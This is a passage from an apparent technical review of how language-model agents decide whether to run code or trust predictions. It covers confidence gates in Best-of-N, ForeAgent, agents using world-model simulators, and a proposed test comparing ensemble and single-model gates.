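To test whether confidence helped, the researchers replaced the confidence-based gate with a random one in eight-hour runs of Best-of-N. The random gate ran half of the programs for which a run was optional. The fixed rules about new best scores and predicted timeouts applied to both gates.

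The agent spent 4.49 hours running programs with the confidence gate, 19% less than the 5.54 hours with the random gate. The scores were 47.2 and 47.4, respectively. The difference of 0.15 points had a standard error of 2.32, so the test did not establish any difference in quality.

The test doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the savings come from which runs the gate skips as well as how many, because they fixed the random rate at 50% instead of matching it to the confidence gate's rate. With a success threshold of 0.50, the confidence gate skips nearly all the optional long runs, so it would save time even if confidence were no better than chance at finding wrong predictions. A fairer control would skip predicted successes and predicted failures at random, each at the rate the confidence gate skips them.

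Best-of-N without a gate scored 39.5 in the eight-hour runs, well below its score with the random gate. The random-gate runs used different seeds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that considering more programs may matter more than choosing carefully which ones to run.

### ForeAgent

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler prediction for the same kind of agent. Their predictor reads two programs and a report on the data, then predicts which program will perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched on, was right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons. Random choice would give 50%, and a rule that favoured the more complex program got 50.8%.

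Checking by running both programs is also imperfect, because the program with the better validation score was better on the final test data only 72.2% of the time. A check therefore reduces the error rate by 10.7 points, from 38.5% to 27.8%. On average, it is worthwhile only if avoiding the worse program is worth at least 9.3 times the resources used to run both. A designer who treated the validation score as the truth would overestimate the benefit of checking and check far too often.

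Zheng and colleagues' agent, ForeAgent, proposes ten changes to a program at each step, compares them in pairs using a threshold of 0.7 on stated confidence, and runs only the winner. They compared it with AIDE, the agent it builds on, in three 12-hour runs on each of five tasks. ForeAgent reached AIDE's final performance in about a sixth of the time and beat 73.9% of human entries on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE.

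The paper's "+6%" improvement is this 4.4-point difference as a percentage of AIDE's score. Most of it came from one task, identifying cacti in aerial photographs, where the score rose from 69.8% to 87.7%. Two of the other scores were unchanged, one rose by 5.6 points and one fell by 1.3. When ForeAgent ran two candidates per step instead of one, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE's. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noisy validation scores, but an average over five tasks can also change a lot by chance.

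The ForeAgent experiments did not include a version without the confidence threshold or one with random choices. The results support using predictions to decide which program to run, but they don't show how much the threshold of 0.7 contributed.

### Agents that choose for themselves

A designer could leave out the gate and let the language model decide when to rely on a predictor. In January 2026, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested this with nine models that can interpret images. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve box-pushing puzzles. At each turn, the model could simulate an action or carry it out.

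The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Even so, six of the nine models did worse on average when they could use it, two improved by 1 or 2 points, and one stayed the same:

| Model | Tasks with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
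| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Forcing the agents to simulate before they acted made performance even worse. After a simulation, agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Agents that simulated more also succeeded less often, though this could be because they simulated more on harder tasks. The turn limit may also have contributed, because a simulation in the published procedure uses a turn just as a real action does, so agents that simulated had fewer turns left to act.

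The study didn't include an explicit gate, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

Results from testing the agent's own choice also apply only to the model tested. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted on a prediction instead of passing the decision on. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models by 25. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold. Models came close to the best possible decisions when told the costs and given more time to reason. Additional training improved their decisions further.

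A fair test should therefore tell the agent how much a check and a mistake each reduce the reward, and let it reason before it chooses whether to check. Otherwise the gate has information that the agent lacks. Ding and colleagues did this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* and found that adding calibrated confidence increased the reward only slightly.

### A direct test of ensembles against single models

None of these studies compares an ensemble gate with a single-model gate. A direct test would run at least three gates on the same facts:

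- one member's calibrated probability
- the ensemble's calibrated mean prediction μ
- a combination of μ and the ensemble uncertainty σ.

If the second gate beats the first, averaging the members' predictions helps. The third gate must beat the second to show that disagreement (σ) adds anything. Without the second gate, a designer could easily credit σ with an improvement that comes from a more accurate mean.

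The test should also compare strategies that use equal amounts of computation. Five calls to a small model may take as long as one call to a larger model, and the larger model's confidence may better indicate when to check the environment. Having one model answer five times is another fair comparison.

The designer should tune each gate's thresholds with the same care on separate tasks, then compare the gates at the same query rates. Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 9% from one of 12%, each gate needs about 1,640 independent guesses. Replaying the same facts through both gates can reduce this number, because the comparison then depends only on the facts that the gates treat differently.

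Some of the test tasks should take place in a changed environment. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, the researchers changed the friction, pushed the block unexpectedly and altered the lighting. They concluded that disagreement indicated how difficult a prediction was, but not whether the situation was new. Disagreement mostly followed how much the block was moving. They doubt that a more diverse ensemble would help, because no measure of disagreement can recover information that all the predictions ignore. The test should therefore also compare the gate with simple rules, such as always checking certain kinds of facts, in case σ does no better.

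Searches of the literature from mid-2025 onward found no direct test of this kind with language-model agents. The closest earlier comparison is Ren and colleagues' test of KnowNo against an ensemble of 20 prompts, but that ensemble returned votes, which cannot separate σ from μ.

Machine-learning programs would be a good setting for a direct test. A check that runs the program successfully typically takes about two minutes, while MLE-World's typical prediction is 160 tokens long, so five predictions would probably take much less time than one run. The main obstacle is training the ensemble members. The single predictor took 43 hours to train on eight high-end GPUs, so training five separately would take more than 210 hours on the same hardware. Training five adapters would take less time, but their predictions might be too similar for the test to be informative.
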